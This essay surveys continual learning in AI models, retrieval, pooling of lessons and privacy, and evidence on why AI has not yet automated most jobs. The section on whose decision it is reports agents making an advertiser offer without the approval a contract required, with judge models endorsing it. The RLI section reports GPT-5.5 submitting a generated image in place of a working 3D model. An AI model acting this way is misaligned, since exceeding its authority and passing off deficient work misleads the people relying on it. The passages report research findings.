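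Talkie's training text was also of lower quality. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine scans of old books as from human transcriptions, and about 70% as efficiently after some cleaning. Some later facts also leaked into the text, including facts about the United Nations.

Other historical models are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on old Polish texts, lists Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions whose training data ends between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), TypewriterLM's prediction error was 30% higher on text from after its cutoff than on text from before it. The increase was 41% for talkie and 42% for Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is 2023. In percentage terms, the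 historical models' errors therefore rose no more on unfamiliar periods than the modern model's did, though Llama's errors were lower throughout.

None of these models is a cognitive core, because they are full of facts about their own time. They aren't especially accurate about that time, either. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and the much larger modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. A fairer test of Karpathy's idea would compare models trained on equally good text, with most of the specific facts removed from one model's text.

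### Looking up a fact and knowing that it matters

Suppose a 50-year-old man sees a doctor about sore knuckles. He also has diabetes, feels tired and has noticed his skin getting darker, which he puts down to gardening. Each of these has common causes, but together they suggest haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. Blood tests can show the excess, and removing blood regularly can prevent further damage.

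A system that already suspects haemochromatosis can quickly look up the right tests. One that has never come across the disease might look up sore knuckles, find arthritis and stop there. If it searched for all four symptoms together, it would probably find the answer, but the man has mentioned only his knuckles, so the system has to know enough to ask about the rest.

Small models have trouble using search results even when they don't have to do the searching. Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant text could distract them when a search program placed whole Wikipedia articles in their context windows. In Apple's experiments, adding documents from the training data lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on specific knowledge from 46.9% to 46.1%. Adding Wikipedia articles raised it to 49.2%, and adding fetched blocks of parameters raised it to 52.4%. These models hadn't been trained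 to follow instructions or use search results, so a core trained to do both should do better.

Knowing what might be relevant also takes much less space than knowing the details. Suppose medicine has 10,000 diseases, and an index links each one to ten signs or symptoms from a list of 1,000. Each link takes about ten bits, so the index takes about a million bits, which half a million parameters could store at two bits each. Doctors also need to know how common each disease is, how it develops and which symptoms tend to appear together. If that makes the index 100 times as large, it needs about 50 million parameters, which is 5% of Karpathy's core.

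Indexes of that size for 1,000 occupations would take 50 billion parameters. That is far too many for the core, though only a small part of the largest models. But a copy working as a doctor would need only the medical index, which it could load the way Apple's system fetches blocks for a topic. This would make a small base practical for much routine work, if a billion parameters are enough for the reasoning.

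An index for one occupation would help less when the explanation lies outside that occupation, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis implies that this often happens in unexpected situations. For example, if a patient's hands hurt because he uses a vibrating drill all day, the doctor needs to know something about building sites.

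## Whether AI systems can learn a job by doing it and share what they learn

A model that can look up every known drug interaction still has to learn in its first weeks at a hospital that one surgeon responds only to phone calls. It could store this lesson in its context window, a file of notes or its parameters. The choice affects how long the model retains the lesson, how many resources that takes and how much detail it keeps.

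### Context, notes and parameters

Suppose a pharmacist corrects a model's draft list of medicines for a patient going home. The correction enters the model's context window and can influence everything the model writes afterwards, without changing its parameters. Models can learn a lot this way. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it did worse translating Kalamang into English.

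But if the pharmacy's messages and records come to 50,000 tokens a day, they fill a million-token window in 20 working days. The model also has to take all that text into account for each new request. Providers save some intermediate results to reduce the expense, but a long history still costs more than a short one.

Written notes last longer. The model records a lesson in a file, and software puts the note back into the context window when it seems relevant, perhaps months later. Storage costs almost nothing, and a person can read the file and correct it. ChatGPT has kept notes about its users since 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic released a tool that lets its Claude models keep files between sessions. The tool and automatic removal of old material from the context window together improved results on one of the company's internal tests by 39%.

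A model that relies on its own notes loses whatever it didn't write down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this loss can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% when OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model had to redo less of its reasoning.

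A developer can collect examples of the work and train the model on them. This updates the model's parameters, which can capture skills that nobody could explain in a note, without taking up room in the context window. But the same parameters also serve older skills, and the model can lose those because nothing in the new examples protects them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single digits. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost most of its ability to add one.

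It happens in language models as well. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then retested it on general knowledge questions. After ordinary training, its score had fallen by 89%. These are some of the remedies that researchers have tried:

- **Replay** mixes old examples with the new ones. This works well, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.
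- **Penalties** discourage changes to parameters that matter for old skills. Training then minimises the error on the new job plus λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, *F*ᵢ measures how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If the protection is too strong, the model can't learn the new job.
- **Adapters** leave the original parameters alone and train a small addition to them. The best-known kind, LoRA, adjusts a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters using two thin grids of 4,096 by 16, which together have less than 1% as many. The general knowledge score in Lin's experiment still fell by 71% with LoRA switched on, although switching an adapter off restores the original model.
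- **Sparse updates** change only the parts of a memory bank that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. With this method, Lin's model learned as many new facts and its score fell by only 11%.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to the page for Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. They base their optimism on a method called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network. Published tests of the method dealt mainly with a related problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn anything new after long training, so a cure for forgetting in large language models is still a prediction.

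| Where the lesson is kept | What it retains | What it costs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nearly everything from recent work | More computing as the history grows | Everything, once the session ends or the window is full |
| Notes | Facts and advice that fit in words | Very little storage, and time to write and search | Whatever the model left out or can't find |
| Parameters | Facts, habits and knacks | Many examples, a training run and new tests | Older skills, unless training protects them |

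### Patel's saxophone student

Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He considered language models' inability to do this a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve within months, but he was limited to what the models could do at the start.

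Patel asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next. He thought no student would learn to play from such instructions, however good they became. Models learned his style within a session after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but they lost it afterwards. Summaries were not enough to prevent this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

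If AI progress stopped, Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) that Patel had tried only a small part of what was possible. Patel could start each session with a collection of examples, since a few paragraphs were enough to teach a model his style. Programmers could explain an improvement in a comment beside the code, as they do for human colleagues. For deeper changes, a company could train adapters and periodically retrain the whole system. Mowshowitz added that employers spend heavily on people, who may take years to become profitable,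 while few companies had put comparable effort into training an AI for one job.

Giving a model examples and comments addresses Patel's complaint about style better than it addresses his saxophone example. It works when somebody already knows what the model needs to remember, but a good editor learns much of what they know after six months by noticing things that nobody pointed out.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that learning on the job matters but disputed that RL differs in kind from how people learn. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he suggested that people mostly notice when something went well or badly and then adjust, much as RL does. He said that models judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that some training on Patel's corrections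 would solve the podcasting problem, and that most of AI's failures at work had other causes, such as plain confusion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research by then. He imagined a clumsy version first, in which developers would retrain a model on records of its recent work every week, and later every day.

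### Whether scores rise with practice

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that many memory tests do not show whether a model can learn a job. They supply the whole history in advance, so a model can pass by finding information in it. Tests that measure whether feedback on early tasks improves performance on later ones provide better evidence. The paper also argues that lessons based on real outcomes or users' corrections are better than a model's own reflections, since a model may store a wrong conclusion and later retrieve it as a fact.

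*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from six kinds of work, including forecasting sales and fixing software. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

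To separate learning from ability, the team also ran each system on the same questions with no memory of earlier ones:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, would have a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% either with its full history or with a program that retrieved the ten most relevant memories. The most expensive system, which maintained a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at $63 a run. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the leading systems is uncertain, but none came close to using all the experience available.

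Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 19.5%, although it is generally a stronger model than Sonnet 4.6, so stronger models don't always learn more. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. When conditions changed, Sonnet with notes was best at carrying lessons over, while Sonnet with its full history adapted faster. The test covered only tens of problems per task and didn't include any system that updated its parameters.

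Newer models appear to learn better, but Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. The models took notes as they played, but all of them scored far below an experienced player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. A strategy guide written by an expert added only two to three and a half objectives. The models kept losing cards to avoidable attacks and tried few of the possible decks.

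Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* found that by October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since improved almost as much as people do.

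The comparison slightly favours people. Epoch AI measured a model's gain against a separate run in which the model had to score well immediately. It measured people's gain from their first two games to their last two. The early games didn't count, so some people may not have tried as hard for points in them, which would make their gain look larger. An outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch chose not to make the models tidy their notes because it considered tidying part of the skill.

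The models' rapid improvement since July weakens Patel's claim that notes can't support real learning. But ten playthroughs take a person 20 to 40 hours, or roughly one working week, and Patel's bet concerns six months. The game also has fixed rules and clear objectives, while a pharmacist has to learn from colleagues who change their minds and patients who never report back.

### The practice that people and models need

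Early game-playing systems needed far more practice than people. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN played each Atari game for more than 900 hours, while the human tester it was compared with practised for about two. By 2021, EfficientZero could beat the typical human score on such games after two hours of play. It partly made up for having less experience by planning with its own model of the game, which took a lot of computing.

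GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people did on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as its human standard. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. When the benchmark launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize later made the standard easier by replacing the second-best player with the median one, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this raised scores only marginally.

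These results measure how well a model can work out the rules of a new game while keeping everything in its context. Training a lasting skill into the parameters still takes far more practice. The spreadsheet skill costed earlier would take 19,200 attempts in a single training run, with 64 attempts at each of 300 tasks. An analyst would probably become competent after a few dozen forecasts, with some help from colleagues.

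Chollet's measure of intelligence would also account for what Astra knew before it started. It may have practised on a great many games during training, whereas most of the public had played far fewer. This practice matters less to an employer, since the developer has already paid for the training. A hospital would care mainly about how many mistakes the model makes before it can do the job there.

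### Ten jobs in one model

If ten copies of a model learn ten jobs, their developer could combine what they learned by having the copies share written notes, by training one model on the records of all ten, or by merging the ten sets of parameters. Sharing notes is the easiest, but each copy would then have to search a growing collection and would miss whatever the notes left out.

Merging works with the changes that training made. If θ₀ is the original set of parameters and θᵢ is the set after learning job *i*, the merged model is

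θ = θ₀ + λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀)

where λ reduces the size of the combined change. This needs no further training, but one job may have raised a parameter that another lowered. In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced a method that removes small changes and settles such conflicts in favour of the stronger direction. They tested it on eight image-recognition tasks, including traffic signs, satellite photographs and makes of car.

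| Average accuracy on eight tasks | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| One model trained on all the data | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Eight models merged by simple averaging | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| Eight models merged by Yadav's method | 73.6% | 86.0% |

One model could therefore hold all eight skills with hardly any loss if it trained on all the data together. Merging models after training lost much more, though the loss was smaller for the larger model. Doing a job is more complicated than recognising pictures, but language models already combine law, medicine and programming in one set of parameters because they trained on all three together.

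The software company Cursor has trained a model on data from many users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and was handling more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. In training, an accepted suggestion earned 0.75 points, a rejected one lost 0.25, and making no suggestion earned nothing, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could release an updated model and collect the data for the next update within about two hours. In September 2025, it reported a version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor pools what the model learns from users on a large scale, but the skill is narrow and every attempt gets immediate feedback.

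Storage is unlikely to prevent a model from learning every occupation. If people commit two bits a second to memory, as Landauer estimated, five years of full-time work would leave them with about 7 × 10⁷ bits, ignoring forgetting. A model that stores two bits per parameter would need 36 million parameters to hold that much, and 36 billion for 1,000 occupations, which is under 4% of a model with a trillion parameters. Manual skills could require much more, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 30 before the occupations filled such a model.

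This is why pooling could enable a learner that is no better than a person at any one job to do far more jobs than any person could. Patel thought a model that learned on the job and combined the lessons from all its copies might quickly become a superintelligence, even with no further progress in algorithms. Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, cautioned that this would take longer if learning from so few examples required a lot of computing. A faulty lesson would also spread to every copy, so a careful developer would test each update before releasing it.

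### What customers keep to themselves

Much of the experience worth pooling belongs to customers. Firms have reason to keep it from competitors, and a hospital may not be legally allowed to share patients' records. OpenAI has said since 2023 that it doesn't train on API customers' data unless they agree. When Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 whether it could train on their chats, it excluded business accounts.

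Removing names from the data doesn't remove all the risk, because models can repeat text they have memorised. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Developers can instead use federated learning, which leaves the data where it is. Google has used it to train keyboard predictions. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker can still sometimes reconstruct part of the text from those changes.

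A stronger protection, differential privacy, adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one customer's data. In its basic form, including or leaving out that data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε. If ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7, so nobody can tell much about a single hospital from the finished model. For a pattern that appears in *n* hospitals, the limit rises to *e*^(*n*ε), which soon becomes too large to restrict much as *n* grows. A model can therefore still learn what 1,000 hospitals have in common, but not what is unique to one of them, though the noise makes it somewhat less accurate.

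Little is lost by leaving knowledge specific to one workplace out of the shared model. If a lesson is useful in *n* workplaces and one copy learns it, pooling saves copies in the other *n* − 1 from having to learn it. Sharing a better way of checking doses for patients with failing kidneys might spare thousands of copies from working it out. Knowing that a particular surgeon dislikes messages is useful in only one hospital, so pooling it across hospitals saves nothing, and a copy elsewhere might apply it to the wrong surgeon. Pooling within that hospital would help if 50 copies worked there, since only one would have to find out.

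Storage size is another reason to keep each workplace's knowledge separate. A month of full-time learning at two bits a second produces about 1.2 million bits, or 144 kilobytes. Storing that much for each of 100 million workplaces in one model would take nearly 60 trillion parameters, far more than any model has, but each workplace could keep its own share in a small file or adapter. Copies can still share general lessons about acquiring local knowledge, such as to ask a new colleague how they prefer to be reached. These lessons would help each copy learn its workplace faster, though it would still have to ask its own colleagues.

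## Why highly capable models have not yet automated most work

People still do most paid work, despite recent advances in AI. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools, had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. In the same month, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves.

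*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Some of them may have lost work to AI and stopped looking. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, though retirement and lower immigration could also account for that.

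Mahoney took AI's small effect on jobs as a sign that nobody had yet collected the knowledge it needs. The November figures are consistent with this idea, but also with almost any other explanation, because they count jobs, not tasks. If AI took over half of an accountant's tasks and the firm gave her other work, the figures would not change. Demand can also shift between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Tests in which models attempt paid work give better evidence of what limits them.

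### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI drew GDPval's 1,320 tasks from well-paid, mostly digital occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US output. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field reads the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. At the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of these comparisons.

The newest scores come from a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its *All evaluations* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. These are Elo ratings, like those of chess players, so a ten-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 51% of comparisons (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−10/400))). The ratings rank models against one another and don't measure how often a model would beat a person.

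The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took people more than 6,000 hours in total, an average of over 25 hours per project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human graders compare the AI's work on each project with what a professional delivered for the same brief, and it passes only if a paying client would consider it at least as good.

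When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since then. The center limited Fable 5's spending to $150 per project. At that limit, each success would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $600 for the freelancer. The client would also have to check about six results to find a good one.

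Missing local knowledge can't explain much of this failure rate, because the freelancers were also outsiders and started from the same brief and files. They did better because they were more skilled. One project called for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. GDPval has much less work of this kind, which probably explains a good part of the difference between the two sets of scores.

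Even a perfect score on either test would leave a lot unknown about whether a model could automate a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what needs doing and gathered the necessary files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

### Mahoney's explanation and its rivals

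Each of the usual explanations predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Uncollected knowledge | Models do much better once they have the know-how and documents that the job depends on |
| Weak on-the-job learning | Models do as well as a newcomer but fall behind someone who has been there for months |
| Unreliability over long tasks | Models fail more often as tasks get longer, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next |
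| Physical work | AI takes over desk jobs long before manual ones |
| Slow adoption by firms | Models already meet employers' standards on work that people still do |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same job. The first two are especially hard to separate, because a model that learned well at work would acquire much of the missing knowledge itself.

### Giving a model what a worker would have

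The most direct test of Mahoney's explanation is to supply the missing knowledge and see what changes. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied it as "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with templates or worked examples. Each skill had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems without giving away the answer to any of them. The team ran 18 combinations of models and software on 87 tasks, with and without the skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

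| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills helped least where pretraining already covered the know-how, as Mahoney's explanation would predict. But they had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the gain on ordinary work is probably smaller. About half of the attempts still failed even with the know-how available.

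The know-how doesn't always have to come from people. When Li and colleagues had models write their own skills before starting tasks in the SkillsBench benchmark, the models did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. But by October, *Skill∞* (2026) reported a method that starts from a generic draft and improves it automatically. On the same benchmark, agents passed 60.7% of the time with these skills, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. However, all SkillsBench tasks have automatic tests that show whether a new version of a skill is better, and few workplaces have anything similar.

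Skills supply occupational knowledge. To study local knowledge, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a drug company in *WorkWorlds* from the disguised records of a real one. They took eight tasks from events at the real company, such as auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life. In half the runs, an agent received only the files an industry expert had picked for the task, usually about nine. In the other half, it could see everything the employee in the relevant position could see, which for some positions was 775 files.

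| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for good work that agents met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which agents read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when they had read it | 82.7% | 84.2% |

Agents that found the right document did equally well in both conditions, so the whole difference came from finding it. The company had already written down everything these tasks required, but the agents didn't know where to look, which an employee learns in the first few weeks. Weak on-the-job learning explains this result better than uncollected knowledge does. The study is small, and the margin of error on the 8.7-point difference runs from 1 to nearly 16 points. The researchers also made sure that the files contained the evidence for every criterion, so the study can't show how much real work depends on things nobody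 has recorded.

Adding unsorted documents can even do harm. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an experiment on software in which unstructured background files made agents less successful and raised the cost of running them by more than 20%.

### Knowing whose decision it is

A television station has to move a local show to make room for a network broadcast, which displaces an advertiser's slot. An AI agent working as programming director updates the listings, tells everyone who needs to know and offers the advertiser a new slot. It makes the offer without the sales manager's approval, although the contract in its files shows that it should have waited.

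*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this simulated workday and 99 others in 60 occupations, with other models playing the colleagues. For each requirement, the researchers recorded where in its files or messages the agent could have learned what to do. Agents met 92.8% of the technical requirements but only 69.7% of those that depended on other people, and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. A common mistake was to refuse to share a secret in a way that revealed it.

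The best agent tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84.0% of the workdays without error at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. Its success rate on a single attempt was 68.2%. At that rate, it would complete a week of five different workdays without a failure about 15% of the time (0.682⁵). Because the agent had the same information on every attempt, missing documents can't explain the variation, and the results are good evidence that it is unreliable.

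Task length doesn't seem to explain why models haven't automated most work. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), models did no worse on projects that take people longer. They take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Longer tasks are harder for models in programming, where researchers have mostly studied length, but length appears to be a poor predictor of success in other work.

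Some of the failures were more than careless mistakes. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read records of the workdays and judge whether the agent had handled them well. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. The models read the two workdays with the unapproved offer 30 times in total and approved every time, often describing the offer and calling it right. So they may not share the human sense of what a programming director is allowed to promise. Mahoney would count that sense as tacit knowledge, even though the rule for this case was in the contract.

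Professionals new to the company also struggled when they took the agent's place, some of them with an AI assistant. They met far fewer of the technical requirements than the average agent and did about as well on discretion. The comparison is unfair to them because they worked on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. Still, it suggests that a capable outsider with the same handbook is no better placed than a model, and that much of an experienced employee's advantage comes from time in the job. If so, the models' poor results at building on experience, as in the early *Earthborne Rangers* tests, would matter a great deal for office work.

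Barres works at the training vendor Mercor. The team kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, so agents would probably do better on a random selection of workdays.

### Programmers and graphic designers

Automation can go far when conditions are good, as it has in software. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with discussions of what went wrong with it, so pretraining covers much of the trade. Programs are also easy to test, so models can easily practice writing them. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour.

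Written knowledge alone may not fully explain AI's progress in programming. AI companies have also concentrated their training on programming, the work is done entirely on computers, and the first customers were software developers.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work remove some of these differences. The institute gave six models 11 tasks, including building data tools, writing short research reports and designing graphics. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The employer, the models and the access to information were therefore the same for every kind of task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

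Graphic design was a good example of the second kind. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. A designer can tell when a chart is too crowded but would have trouble writing a rule for it, and the model didn't learn to recognize crowding from the samples alone.

Automatic scoring also works less well for design than for code. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from a leading AI agent and adjusted it until it agreed with human graders about older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of RLI projects, while human graders passed the model on only 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for instance, a grader had to open the 3D file and inspect it. A laboratory that used this judge to train AI models in design would reward a lot of bad work. For design, the evidence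 favours a narrower form of Mahoney's explanation. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, and developers need human judges to teach it, but nothing suggests they would have to question every designer in the world.

Programming also includes open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. No missing document would have helped, because the agents had to discover the knowledge themselves. They could also measure their results, so automatic scoring doesn't guarantee success at research.

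### Manual work and willing employers

Many jobs require physical work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but noted that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. A hospital pharmacist, for example, checks prescriptions on a screen but also has to look at the tablets and talk to patients. Robots still have trouble in unstructured surroundings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though self-driving vehicles are a notable exception.

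Driving is an exception even though it is physical, relies largely on tacit knowledge, and involves awkward junctions that differ from town to town. Developers overcame these obstacles by recording driving on a huge scale with sensor-equipped cars and by training their systems extensively in simulators. Hospital wards and building sites offer far fewer recordings and require a much wider variety of movements. In manual jobs, physical difficulty and missing know-how are therefore closely connected, and better documents would do little about either. Neither can explain why people still do desk jobs.

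Slow adoption could explain why people still do tasks that models already do well, and GDPval suggests there are quite a few of these. It can't explain why models fail tests, since testing a model doesn't require any employer to adopt it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But people can use a chatbot every day and still keep their jobs, so this growth is weak evidence of how fast firms are handing over work.

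Epoch AI quickly began to automate part of its basic chart-making, which it dropped from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. It kept the other tasks in its tests because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in a result that meets 65% of the requirements. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newest models also fell short of the institute's standard for employees. Slow adoption is therefore most plausible as an explanation for routine tasks that are easy to check, especially at firms less interested in AI than Epoch. A hospital also has to consider who is responsible if a model approves the wrong dose, so it may keep a pharmacist on that task long after the model has become more accurate.

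## How the answer changes the estimated cost

A developer that wanted AI to fill every paid job would have to build a base model, teach it each occupation, let its copies learn the particulars of each position, and then keep them running. As a formula:

Total = *B* + *N* × *O* + *J* × *L* + *R*

*B* is the cost of the base, *N* the number of occupations, *O* the cost of learning one occupation, *J* the number of positions, *L* the cost of local learning in one position, and *R* the running costs. Developers pay *O* once for each occupation, because they can copy the result, but they pay *L* for every position.

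The three positions disagree about which kind of learning costs the most.

| Position | Largest cost of learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full stock of knowledge must be collected | *J* × *L*, with every living person in place of every job | People have to explain what they know, which gives Mahoney's $1 quadrillion |
| A human-level base and the ability to learn are enough | *J* × *L* | Copying makes occupations cheap, but each workplace is different |
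| Written knowledge and training skill by skill are enough | *N* × *O* | Each skill needs its own exercises |

Exercises for one skill, spreadsheet forecasting, cost $1.3 million in the earlier estimate. At that price, an economy with 1,000 occupations and 100 skills in each would need $130 billion of exercises, assuming practice at one skill never helps with another. Supporters of this position still have to include the cost of local learning, but they expect context windows and notes to keep it low.

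### The lifetime anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, one that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The report, usually called Bio Anchors, compares the training of such a model with several biological processes. One of them, the lifetime anchor, is a person's own upbringing. Cotra assumed that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

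10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II. Cotra thought a machine would probably need more than a person, so she put her median for this anchor about 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷. GPT-3 had already trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also have a head start from evolution, such as knowing what faces look like.

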